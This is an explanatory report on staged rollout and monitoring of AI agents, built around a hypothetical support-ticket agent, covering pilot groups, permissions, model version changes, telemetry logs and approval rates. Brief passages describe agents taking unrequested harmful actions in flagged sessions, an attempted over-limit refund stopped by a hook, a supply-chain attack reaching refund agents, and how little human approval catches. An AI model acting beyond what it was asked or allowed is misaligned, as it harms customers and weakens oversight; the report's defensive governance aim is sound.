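# Staged rollout of AI agents, and how a model upgrade can change what an agent does

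## The parts of a deployed agent and what a staged rollout changes

A staged rollout enables a capability for a small group of people first, then widens access in steps that depend on what monitoring shows. Organisations increasingly use staged rollouts for AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside the conversation. For example, an agent asked about a late parcel can look up the order, message the courier and refund the postage, where a chatbot would only write an answer.

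Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organisations deploy agents incrementally, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks. This is the conclusion of their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Singapore's government framework also recommends gradual rollout with continuous monitoring, according to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

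### A support-ticket agent and its parts

Suppose a company sells household goods online and receives about a thousand support tickets a day. It sets up an agent to sort them. The agent may read the customer database, draft replies for staff to send, and issue refunds of up to $20.

A customer writes that she paid twice for a $14 lamp. The model receives her ticket along with its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and it requests a lookup of her account. Software around the model runs the lookup and returns two charges for one order. The model then requests a $14 refund. The software checks the amount against the refund limit, passes the request to the payment system and returns the confirmation. Finally, the model drafts a reply and files the ticket under billing. Each of these tool calls is an action, and no programmer fixed their order in advance. *Trustworthy agents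 in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, makes this freedom the core of its definition of an agent, which directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a script like a conventional program.

The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic uses the term for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, and counts tools separately. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, defines it more broadly as the infrastructure that turns model output into external action, keeps state between calls to the model, constrains which actions can go ahead, and handles memory and recovery. The broader definition suits a rollout better because an administrator has to keep track of all of it: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions, the memory, the loop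 that runs tool calls, and the permission checks.

A deployment is a particular combination of model version, harness, settings, permissions and users in real use. The ticket agent's deployment is described below, where the "provider" is the company that supplies the model, the "administrator" is whoever configures the agent inside the adopting company, and the "users" are the support staff who work with it.

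| Part | In the ticket agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact trained model that reads the ticket and chooses the next action | The provider builds and retires versions; the administrator selects one |
| System prompt | Ticket categories, tone of replies, refund policy | The administrator |
| Tools | Account lookup, draft reply, refund | The administrator connects them; the provider supplies some ready-made ones |
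| Permissions | Lookups run freely; refunds stop at $20 | The administrator sets the limits; users may approve or block actions within them |
| Reasoning-effort setting | How much working-out the model does before it acts | The provider sets a default; the administrator, and in some products the user, can change it |
| Users | Twelve people on the billing desk | The administrator |

The customers who write the tickets are not users in this sense, because they don't configure anything. They do supply the inputs and bear many of the consequences.

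A system prompt can tell the model never to refund more than $20, but that limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction. Permissions can enforce the same limit whatever the model does, by having the harness reject any refund request above $20. If a company sets the limit only in the prompt, changing the model can change whether the limit holds.

Users, administrators and model providers share control over several of these parts. In Anthropic's own applications, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, so a support worker might let the agent read accounts freely but require approval for every refund. Administrators can also restrict what a model does. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organisation's settings can disable web search even for a model that supports it. Changes to defaults are easier to miss. OpenAI's *Changelog*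 (2026) lists, among the updates that came with the model GPT-5.5 in April, that reasoning effort "now defaults to `medium`". A company that had left the setting blank would have taken on that default when it moved to GPT-5.5, perhaps without knowing that the setting had changed as well as the model.

### More people, more powers, a different model

Once the ticket agent is running, the company can change the deployment in three ways that are easy to confuse.

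A staged rollout can give the agent to more people, for example by expanding from the twelve on the billing desk to all ninety support staff. The model, prompt and tools stay the same, but the tickets change, because the larger group includes the warranty desk, which handles complaints that the billing desk never sees.

A new stage of the rollout can give the agent more powers, such as a refund limit raised to $100 or permission to send replies without a person reading them first. The staff and the tickets stay the same, but a single action can do more harm.

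A rollout stage can instead replace the model. The staff, tickets, tools and limits stay the same, but a different model chooses the actions. The old model may have had access to the refund tool for six weeks and never used it on a ticket without an order number. Using it on such a ticket is an unused permission, meaning something the agent is allowed to do but has not yet done. The new model could do it on the first morning, because the configuration doesn't prevent it.

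Giving more people access to an agent, or giving the agent new powers, is a visible administrative decision. Somebody edits a list of users or a permission, usually after a discussion, and the edit is recorded with a name and a date. But a new model can arrive as one changed line in a configuration file. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* describes a product that lets a team switch a running agent to a different model without reinstalling the application around it. The vendor says a configuration change takes effect in under 200 milliseconds. This is convenient, but it makes replacing the model, which chooses every action the agent takes, look like adjusting a setting.

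Even careful procedures for tracking changes to an agent can omit the model. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises companies to keep a complete change history of an agent's behavioural configuration, including system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. The list does not include the model version. A team that tracked only the listed items could upgrade the model, see refunds double and find no entry in the change history for that week.

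### Version pins and aliases

The provider can also replace the model. How the harness names the model it calls largely determines whether the provider can do this unannounced. A version pin is a setting that fixes the exact model version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes fixed versions, or snapshots, as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent.

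Nobody can reliably tell a pin from an alias by its name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-6` identifies a single fixed snapshot, although it has no date and is commonly mistaken for a pointer to the newest one. The similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. At OpenAI, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Other aliases are meant to move to new models. OpenAI's changelog lists four releases or updates of the snapshot behind `chat-latest` between 5 May and 6 August 2026, each with a recommendation that companies use a different, named model for production work. A ticket agent built on `chat-latest` in early May would have run on several models by the end of the summer without any edit by its administrator.

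Companies that reach a model through a cloud service also have an upgrade setting to check. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, lets the administrator choose an upgrade policy for each standard deployment. The deployment can move to a new version when that version becomes the default, move only when its current version expires, or never move automatically. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and warns that customers may notice changes in behaviour after an upgrade. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, describes automatic updating as the default policy. So a company that has never changed this setting will have its model replaced on a date Microsoft chooses, with as little as two weeks to test the new version.

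Pinning a model version doesn't fix everything that affects an agent's behaviour. Anthropic keeps the trained model behind an identifier fixed, but it sometimes changes the infrastructure around it, including the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word of output. These changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made such a change in March 2026, when it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images. The model kept its name, and customers didn't have to do anything. A company whose ticket agent was built on GPT-5.4 and read photographs of broken lamps would have had a slightly different agent afterwards.

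Pins also expire. On Azure, a deployment that has opted out of upgrades returns errors once Microsoft retires its model. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a notice that several pinned GPT-5 versions will shut down on 10 December 2026. One of them has the date 7 August 2025 in its name, about sixteen months before the shutdown. A pin therefore lets the administrator decide when the model changes, but only until the provider retires the pinned version.

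Replacing the model matters so much for a rollout because the records from a pilot describe the model in combination with the agent's other parts. Liu recommends evaluating a deployed agent as a pair of model and harness, and cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of a set of programming problems on its own and 95.1% inside a loop that let it work iteratively. Those figures are old and concern coding, but they show how much an agent's performance can depend on the harness. Anthropic writes that a single model generation can also "meaningfully shift what agents are able to do".

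### Where staged release comes from

Staged release is older than language models. Web companies developed it because testing before release never covers everything that real users do. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes the basic form. A team installs the new version alongside the old one, sends a few users to it, watches for problems, and sends more users as confidence grows. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground as a warning, because toxic gas affected the birds first.

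Google's *Canarying Releases* adds a comparison between the canary, which is the small part of the service that receives the change, and the control, which is the rest. Engineers use the comparison to decide whether to continue the rollout. In Google's example, a defective version fails on 20% of requests. If that version receives 5% of traffic, the defect causes 1% of all requests to fail (0.05 × 0.20). At a thousand requests a day, that is ten failures instead of the two hundred that would occur if the version received all the traffic.

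Developers usually do this with a feature flag, a condition in the program that turns a function on or off for a given user without new code. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, gives the example of a flag that switches a new algorithm on for a random 1% of users and leaves the other 99% on the old one. He distinguishes this from switching a feature on for a hand-picked set of employees or volunteers, which he calls a "Champagne Brunch". The twelve people on the billing desk are closer to a Champagne Brunch because they are not a random sample.

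AWS applies the same method to agents when it advises starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic. But several of the conditions that make canaries work well for web pages hold only partly for agents.

Ordinary software is largely repeatable. A defect that breaks the checkout page for one order with two delivery addresses will generally break it for the next such order too. An agent, by contrast, may handle a ticket correctly on Monday and refund the wrong order when given the same ticket on Tuesday. Liu cites τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers under a company's rules. On its retail tasks, leading agents succeeded in all eight attempts at a task less than 25% of the time. The models tested date from 2024, so the result is no guide to current success rates. Repeated attempts are still worth measuring, because one good outcome on a ticket does not establish that the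 agent will handle the same ticket well again.

The signals to monitor also differ. Google recommends watching error codes and response times for its example web service, because users notice when a page fails or loads slowly. Neither signal would show that the ticket agent had refunded the wrong customer, because the payment would go through quickly and without an error. The harm is in someone's bank account, outside the system the engineers are monitoring, and may be discovered only when a person complains or checks. Google's arithmetic also assumes that each failure does about as much harm as any other, which is reasonable for page loads. But an agent with permission to email the whole customer list could do the most harm it can in one action, even if it handles only 5% of traffic.

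*Canary Release* describes a simple remedy for a bad version of a web service, which is to reroute users to the old one. For agents, AWS sets a target of under five minutes for restoring an earlier configuration. Either kind of rollback changes how the next ticket is handled, but it doesn't reverse refunds the agent has already paid or recall replies it has already sent to customers.

After six weeks with the billing desk, the company has to decide whether the agent's logs justify opening it to the other seventy-eight staff, and with which powers. If the provider replaces the model in week seven, the company also has to decide how far a record of the old model's actions is evidence about the new one.

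## Choosing the first users and the first permissions

A company begins a staged rollout by choosing a pilot group, the first users to receive the agent, and deciding what the agent may do for them. A small group and few permissions limit the harm from an early mistake, but they also limit what the company can learn, because the pilot's records cover only those users and the permitted actions.

### Who goes first

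*Pilot a new Copilot feature or model in your enterprise* is a tutorial from the software-hosting company GitHub for companies that use its coding assistant, Copilot. It recommends choosing participants who will report problems and who will use the feature on projects that matter to the company, because usage and cost figures from throwaway projects are not very informative. The group should include senior and junior people from several teams, since a feature that helps one team may not help another. The tutorial suggests running the pilot for four to six weeks to cover at least one full billing cycle.

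The twelve people on the billing desk use the ticket agent for real work, but they belong to one team and see one kind of ticket. A group of twelve from billing, warranty and deliveries, including a couple of recent hires, would produce a more useful record in the same number of weeks.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* puts more weight on enthusiasm. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, carries out tasks using a person's files and connected applications. The guide advises companies to include two or three "champions" from each department in the pilot group, chosen from people who already experiment with AI tools or who volunteered. Champions can teach their colleagues and are likely to report problems, but their experience is a poor predictor of how everyone else will get on with the agent.

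Volunteers are likely to give an agent the tasks it is good at, word their requests carefully and recognise its usual mistakes. They may also keep using it after it performs badly, which makes adoption look steadier than it would be among staff who did not volunteer.

Suppose 30 of the company's 90 support staff are enthusiasts, who catch 90% of the agent's wrong drafts before sending them, while the other 60 catch 60%. If only enthusiasts join the pilot, 10 of every 100 wrong drafts reach a customer. If all 90 staff use the agent and handle equal numbers of drafts, 30 of every 100 do, three times the pilot's rate. Running the pilot longer with the same people would not correct this underestimate, because they would still be more careful readers than the rest of the staff.

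Enthusiastic volunteers can also make the agent look worse than it would in ordinary use. They may try strange requests and set off actions that ordinary staff would never prompt. So the company can't correct for their enthusiasm by discounting the pilot's results by a fixed amount.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises starting with trained or experienced users. Trained users are more likely to notice a wrong refund before it goes out, which matters most in the first weeks. A company can follow this advice and still have the mixed group GitHub prefers by picking people from each desk's rota and then training them. Their results remain a fair guide as long as everyone who joins later gets the same training.

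### What the agent may do at first

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to reach a goal. A company can restrict either one. It could withhold the refund tool from the ticket agent, or provide the tool and require a person to approve each refund.

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, written for agents that run automated workflows on software projects, arranges the options in levels. At the lowest level, the agent only reports. For the customer who paid twice for a $14 lamp, it would note the duplicate charge and leave the rest to staff.

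The next level of permission is previewed writes, where the agent prepares the exact refund request and the harness shows it to a person without sending it. GitHub calls this "staged" mode, which is easy to confuse with a staged rollout. Previews are usually enough when the main doubt is about the agent's judgement, because a reviewer can see whether it picked the right order and amount.

Previews can't show what happens when two actions conflict. If the same customer writes twice about the lamp, two sessions of the agent might pick up the two tickets at the same moment. Each session would find the duplicate charge and propose a $14 refund, and each proposal would look correct. The company would find out whether it pays her twice only when both requests reached a payment system.

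GitHub's third rung, shadow evaluation, covers such cases. The agent acts on a safe stand-in for the live system, such as a test copy of the payment system, and staff inspect the result. GitHub recommends it when a team needs to test simultaneous actions, duplicates or permissions that cross between systems. It differs from a shadow run, in which a new version works on real inputs but none of its actions take effect.

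At the highest permission level, the agent writes directly to the live system. If teams plan to compare the agent's predictions with outcomes, GitHub advises saving each prediction when the agent makes it, because reconstructing predictions from event logs is unreliable.

An agent can have different levels of permission for different actions. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, did this with an agent for its own IT tickets. Before going live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an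 engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, and the account includes the licence fees Dayos saved but no error rate, so the example illustrates a way to sort actions but isn't evidence of how well it worked.

Similarly, the ticket agent could start out able to look up accounts freely and preview refunds, but without access to the tool that closes accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that the people who design or run the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

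They also describe a hypothetical support-ticket agent much like this one. The company connects a scheduling tool from another supplier without reviewing its privileges, and the system keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. An attacker takes over the scheduling tool, uses the stored permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions for every request would make this attack harder, and so would isolating the agent that reads tickets from the one that pays out money. A pilot with careful users could miss this weakness because none of them would attack the system.

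Browser agents need limits on which sites they can visit. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can read, click and navigate websites on a user's behalf, so limiting it to a few tools does little to confine it. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive list of permitted sites and adding more as the company becomes comfortable with how the extension behaves. Administrators can also block sites that the agent must never visit. The household-goods company might begin with its courier's tracking page and leave its bank off the list.

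### The controls that administrators have

A company can run the pilot it has designed only if the vendor's settings allow it. GitHub, Anthropic and Microsoft differ in how small a group administrators can choose and how finely administrators can limit the agent's access. Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant has separate settings for agents and for connectors, which link the assistant to other data sources. Microsoft's *Staged rollout for connectors* covers the connector settings.

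| Vendor | Smallest audience for a new capability | Finest limit on tools or data |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Everyone who gets a Copilot licence through one organisation | A whole feature or model |
| Anthropic (Enterprise plans) | A group of users, through a custom role | A single tool within a connector |
| Microsoft | Chosen users or groups | A whole connector, for up to 100 users and 15 groups |

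GitHub's control is the coarsest of the three. A company's GitHub account can contain several organisations, each with its own members and projects, and an administrator enables a feature for one organisation at a time. A developer who belongs to the pilot organisation but gets her Copilot licence through another one stays outside the pilot. To limit the pilot to exactly twelve people, the company can create a new organisation for them, but then it has to move or duplicate their access to code. GitHub warns that this may not work well for its cloud agent, which relies on context from the company's code repositories.

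According to Anthropic's Cowork guide, as of June 2026 an administrator could enable a connector only for the whole organisation, and each user then linked an account. Enterprise administrators can now set each connector, or each tool within it, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for a custom role, a named set of permissions that they assign to groups. The company could let the pilot group's agent read payments without approval, require approval for refunds, and block the payment connector for everyone else.

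Custom roles apply only to members whose account type is "Custom". Users on the standard account type get every connector the organisation has enabled, subject to any organisation-wide limits on the connectors' tools. If a company with ninety staff builds a careful role for its pilot group but leaves everyone else on the standard type, it has opened the connector to all ninety.

Second, permissions from different roles add up. If one role blocks refunds and another allows them, a person with both roles can use the refund tool. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to set it in the organisation-wide policy for that tool, which no role can exceed. She can view a member's effective role to see their combined permissions.

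Roles can also widen on their own. A role set to "All capabilities" or "All generally available" picks up new capabilities as Anthropic launches them, and "All capabilities" includes those still in beta. A role set to "Only selected" includes only the capabilities the administrator has chosen. This is the sensible setting for a pilot, because otherwise the agent can gain a new capability halfway through without anyone at the company deciding to grant it.

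Even a selected list of permissions needs an occasional check. Anthropic sometimes creates a separate permission for something users could already do. When it did this for remote control of its coding agent, Claude Code, it turned the new permission on in roles that already included Claude Code, so that users would keep their access. An administrator who had never seen the permission would find it already on.

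Approval defaults also vary within a single product. For each task in Cowork, Anthropic requires users to approve any connector tools that can change things, unless an administrator relaxes the rule. But a separate "Automatically approve" mode is available by default, and new tasks in Cowork's Chrome panel start in that mode. An administrator who wants people to approve actions during a browser pilot has to change this setting first. Cowork's network restrictions also don't cover web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors.

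Microsoft's early-access programme for new AI features, Frontier, is closed by default, but administrators can open it to everyone or to specific users. They can also assign a single agent to chosen people or security groups. During a connector pilot, choosing "End Staging" releases the connector's results to every user who has access to them, so an administrator who wants to withdraw the connector should remove people from the pilot list instead.

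### Budgets and runaway activity

Agents cost money each time they work, and even a small group can use more than its licences cover. GitHub gives the example of 20 developers who each use 3,000 credits in a month. Their licences include 1,900 credits each, and further credits cost $0.01 each, so the group would pay an extra $220 that month.

- Expected use is 20 × 3,000 = 60,000 credits.
- The included allowance is 20 × 1,900 = 38,000 credits.
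- The remaining 22,000 credits cost $220.

GitHub advises setting the ceiling slightly above this figure. But it pools the included credits across the enterprise, so other teams can use up the pilot group's share. If they emptied the pool before the pilot began, all 60,000 credits would be chargeable and the same work would cost $600.

A spending cap also limits how long a malfunctioning agent can run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fault in which agents keep revising their plans and handing tasks to one another, making more and more tool calls until they strain the system. Each call uses credits, so a cap eventually stops the loop even if nobody notices it. The agencies also recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

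Some spending caps stop a looping agent sooner than others. GitHub's budget for an organisation covers only charges beyond the included pool, so with the pool intact, a looping agent could use 38,000 credits before that budget counted anything. Even then, usage continues past the limit unless the administrator has chosen to stop it there. GitHub's budget for individual users works better against loops because it also counts included credits and always stops usage at the limit. Anthropic's Enterprise plans offer a per-user limit for each group and an optional shared monthly budget, according to *Manage groups and group spend limits on Enterprise plans*. When a person belongs to several groups, the strictest spending limit applies, which is the opposite of the rule for permissions.

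Credits measure how much an agent does, which is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The ticket agent's $20 refund limit is also not enough, because it applies to each refund and doesn't limit the total. At a thousand tickets a day, an agent that refunded $20 on every ticket would pay out $20,000 without breaking the limit. A daily refund cap of $500 would stop it after 25 such refunds, and staff could handle any further valid claims by hand.

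### More people first, or more powers?

Once the first stage has passed its go or no-go decision, the company can add users or extend the agent's powers. Public guidance doesn't specify which should come first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. IMDA suggests controlling who can use the agent, which tools it has and which systems are exposed to it.

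They differ more on how far the expansion should go. The cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad access. Taken strictly, this advice rules out the ticket agent, which reads customer records and pays out money. IMDA treats sensitive data and irreversible actions as factors that raise the risk, and leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A company that wanted to follow the agencies more closely could show the agent only order numbers and charges, and have staff issue the refunds.

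To compare the two routes roughly, suppose that tickets are spread evenly across the staff, so that the twelve pilot users handle about 133 of the thousand daily tickets. Suppose also that one ticket in a hundred ends in a wrong refund of the maximum amount.

| Change | Tickets a day | Refund limit | Wrong refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133 | $20 | about $27 |
| All ninety staff | 1,000 | $20 | $200 |
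| Higher refund limit | 133 | $100 | about $133 |
| Both at once | 1,000 | $100 | $1,000 |

On these numbers, raising the limit costs less than adding the other seventy-eight people. But the calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, and it may well rise when the warranty desk's complaints arrive. Finding that out is cheaper while each mistake costs at most $20. Some permissions also have no upper limit on the harm they can cause. If the agent could send replies without review, a single message with wrong safety advice about a faulty lamp could do more damage than months of mistaken refunds.

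The main argument against adding people first is that it can prolong a tedious stage. Ninety people approving hundreds of routine previews a day may stop reading them. IMDA warns about such alert fatigue and about over-trusting a system that has been reliable so far. Approvals given without reading are weak evidence that the agent is ready for more autonomy. For a harmless, reversible action, it may be better to let the agent act alone within the pilot group and check a sample afterwards, as Dayos does with password resets.

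For most other powers, it is safer to add users under the existing limits first, then give each new power to a small group before everyone else gets it. IMDA describes a similar approach to coding agents at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). From October 2025, GovTech gave its own developers coding agents, but allowed the agents only on lower-risk systems and barred them from connecting to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved tools.

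The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published its account in mid-2026. GovTech planned to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, then to vendors and contractors. It would open tool connections to its own developers first, starting with the design program Figma, and gradually to the rest of government. New users would therefore start with an agent that GovTech had already used for months, while the most experienced users tried the new connections. IMDA gives no count of errors or incidents from either phase, so the case illustrates a workable order but does not prove that it prevented harm.

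GovTech's second phase adds people and permissions at around the same time, which is manageable when they go to different groups. If the household-goods company added seventy-eight staff and raised the refund limit for all of them on the same Monday, and wrong refunds doubled by Friday, it would struggle to tell which change caused the increase. Making the changes a few weeks apart would make the cause much easier to find.

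## What the monitoring data shows and how to review it

To find out why wrong refunds doubled, the company needs a record of what the agent did. It can get one from telemetry, the records of prompts, tool calls, approvals, errors and cost that the deployed system sends automatically. For example, Anthropic publishes a detailed list of the records that Claude Code and Cowork can send. Both use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, so a company can collect the records in the log system it already runs. Neither sends the company anything until someone configures an address for the records.

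### The main events

Claude Code and Cowork record what happens in a session as a series of events. Five kinds matter most for a review.

| Event | When the software records it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | A user submits a request | The user, the time and the length of the request |
| Model request | The harness gets a response from the model | The model's name, the cost and the time taken |
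| Error | A call to the model fails | The error message and the number of attempts |
| Tool decision | A person, a setting or a program allows or refuses a tool call | The tool, the decision and where it came from |
| Tool result | A permitted tool call finishes | The tool, whether it ran without an error, and the time taken |

The software gives each user prompt an identifier, `prompt.id`, and attaches it to every event that follows until the next prompt. Filtering the log by one identifier returns everything the agent did for that request.

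Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at Elastic, a search-software company, can rebuild a whole session after a suspicious tool call by ordering its events by sequence number. Those numbers restart when a session resumes after a pause, so Anthropic advises sorting by time and using sequence numbers only to order events with the same timestamp.

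The model's name matters because a session can use several models. Claude Code can pass part of a task to a subagent, a helper that may run on a different model, and a fallback model can take over after a refusal. Records of tool decisions and results don't include the model's name. But in recent versions of Claude Code, they include the identifier of the model response that requested the tool, so a reviewer can match each action to the model that requested it.

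If the provider replaced the ticket agent's model on a Wednesday, the company could count refunds separately for the old and new models, but only if the log records a fixed version rather than an alias. Claude Code also records the reasoning-effort level it sends with a request, which would help the company notice if that setting had changed too.

### One refund, line by line

The customer who paid twice for a $14 lamp writes in, and someone on the billing desk gives her ticket to the agent. The trace below is invented, but it follows the format of Claude Code's events. Every line has the same `prompt.id`, and the letters A to D replace longer request identifiers. The company uses a hook, a small program that runs before a tool call, to reject refunds above $20. A person approves the refunds that pass.

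| Time | Event | Recorded by default | Added when tool details are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | User prompt | 212 characters | |
| 09:14:06 | Model request A | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | |
| 09:14:06 | Tool decision, from A | `mcp_tool`, accepted, source `config` | `lookup_account` |
| 09:14:07 | Tool result, from A | `mcp_tool`, succeeded | `lookup_account`, customer 5120 |
| 09:14:10 | Model request B | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | |
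| 09:14:10 | Tool decision, from B | `mcp_tool`, rejected, source `hook` | `issue_refund` |
| 09:14:14 | Model request C | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | |
| 09:14:16 | Tool decision, from C | `mcp_tool`, accepted, source `user_temporary` | `issue_refund` |
| 09:14:17 | Tool result, from C | `mcp_tool`, succeeded | `issue_refund`, order 88213, $14 |
| 09:14:21 | Model request D | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | |

The log records the length of the staff member's request but not its text. Four seconds later, the model responds with a call to look up an account. The source `config` means the harness allowed the lookup without human approval. The lookup ran without error.

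In response B, the model attempts a refund and the hook rejects the call. Claude Code doesn't produce a result event for a rejected call, so a reviewer who read only the results would not know about the attempt.

The amount of the rejected refund is also missing. For tools that a company connects itself, Anthropic lists the full arguments as part of the result event, and this call had no result event. The model probably asked to refund both $14 charges, because together they come to $28, which is over the limit. The session transcript or the hook's own records could confirm that.

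The model then attempts a $14 refund. The source `user_temporary` means the staff member clicked "Yes" for this call, and she did so within two seconds. The payment goes through, and response D contains the draft reply.

With tool details off, the reviewer would see three calls labeled `mcp_tool`, one of them rejected, and could not tell the lookup from the refunds. Even with the details on, "succeeded" means only that the tool ran without an error. The log would look the same if order 88213 belonged to another customer, so she has to check the order in the payment system.

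### A weekly review

A reviewer can work through a week of logs in five steps:

1. List every distinct type of action and what it acted on, including calls that the harness refused.
2. Count each type per 100 sessions.
3. Flag any type that has never appeared before.
4. Read the flagged sessions in full, along with a random sample of the rest.
5. Check who or what approved each action.

Suppose the billing desk's agent handled 600 tickets last week, each in its own session. Part of the reviewer's list might look like this:

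| Action and target | Count | Per 100 sessions | Seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account of the customer who wrote | 720 | 120 | Yes |
| Look up another customer's account | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Refund an order that the ticket mentions | 90 | 15 | Yes |
| Refund on a ticket without an order number | 3 | 0.5 | No |

A reviewer who only counted entries by tool would have missed the ones most worth reading. The six lookups of other customers' accounts use the same tool as the 720 ordinary lookups, and the three refunds without an order number use the same tool as the other 90 refunds.

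Rates let reviewers compare weeks with different numbers of tickets. If the company opened the agent to all ninety staff, it might see 700 refunds in a week instead of 93. At 5,000 tickets, that would be 14 refunds per 100 sessions, slightly below the earlier rate of 15.5. Reviewers can later use the same rates to compare two models' logs.

A new type of action isn't necessarily a mistake. The three customers may have forgotten to include their order numbers, and the agent may have found the right orders from their accounts. The reviewer reads all three sessions, decides whether the company wants the agent to do this, and adds the action to the list with the date and model version. Comparing that list with the agent's permissions also shows which permissions the agent hasn't used, and the pilot provides no evidence of how it would use them.

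The random sample catches problems that nobody thought to write a flag for. Suppose the reviewer's flags pick out 40 of the 600 sessions, and she finds a wrong action in 10 of them. She also reads 56 of the remaining 560, chosen at random, and finds a wrong action in 2. Those 56 are a tenth of the unflagged sessions, so she estimates that 20 unflagged sessions contain a wrong action, twice as many as she found through the flags. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, and the number of sessions she needs to read depends on the decision the company has to make.

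She also needs a consistent way to grade what she finds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of flagged coding sessions from May and June 2026 that scored actions on two scales from 0 to 10. One scale measured how severe the harm was, from an easily reversed change to a local file to irreversible damage across a company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A $14 refund to the wrong person would score low for harm. It would also score low on the second scale if the staff member had only asked for a summary of the ticket.

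In the study, 6.3% of flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those where an automated check approved actions. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. Because the study covered only flagged sessions, neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents cause serious harm in ordinary use.

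### Who approved it, and how much that is worth

The tool decision event records where each approval came from. The source is `user_temporary` when a person clicks "Yes" and `hook` when a hook approves the call. But `config` covers many cases, including company policy, a user's own rules, and tools that Claude Code treats as safe, and the event does not record which rule applied.

Some calls are logged as `config` because a person's earlier choice allowed them. When a user of Claude Code's command-line version chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the log shows `user_permanent` once and then `config` for later calls that match the saved rule. If a staff member chose this option for the first of 90 refunds, the other 89 could go through without anyone reviewing them. A reviewer who sees a long run of `config` refunds should check whether the company meant to allow them automatically.

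The decision can also be automated. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews tool calls instead of the user, sorting actions into safe and risky. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. The classifier's decisions also appear as `config`, but recent versions add its verdict. A check that fails partway through can also produce a "block" verdict, so a sudden increase in blocked calls doesn't always mean that the agent is attempting more risky actions.

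A person's approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

Most of the requests may have been fine, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Anthropic tested attention more directly in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

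The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than staff with real customers. Anthropic also published the study to support making auto mode the default, and reported that its classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the study shows how little a click can add. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous, and people approve 86.4% of the dangerous requests and 97% of the others. The share of approved requests that are dangerous is then:

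(0.01 × 0.864) ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.009

So 0.9% of approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests. On these numbers, human approval removes about a tenth of the risk, but this is only an illustration because the two approval rates come from different groups of people.

People do reject an agent's proposals when the decision seems worth their time. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. For the ticket agent, this suggests asking staff to approve fewer, more important actions.

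The company can also check how carefully staff read approval requests. Claude Code has an optional feature, still in beta, that records how long each call waited for a permission decision. Someone who approves a refund after two seconds, as in the trace above, has had little time to open the order and compare the amounts. The company could also put a few deliberately wrong refunds among the previews and count how many of them staff catch.

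### Why adoption figures say little about safety

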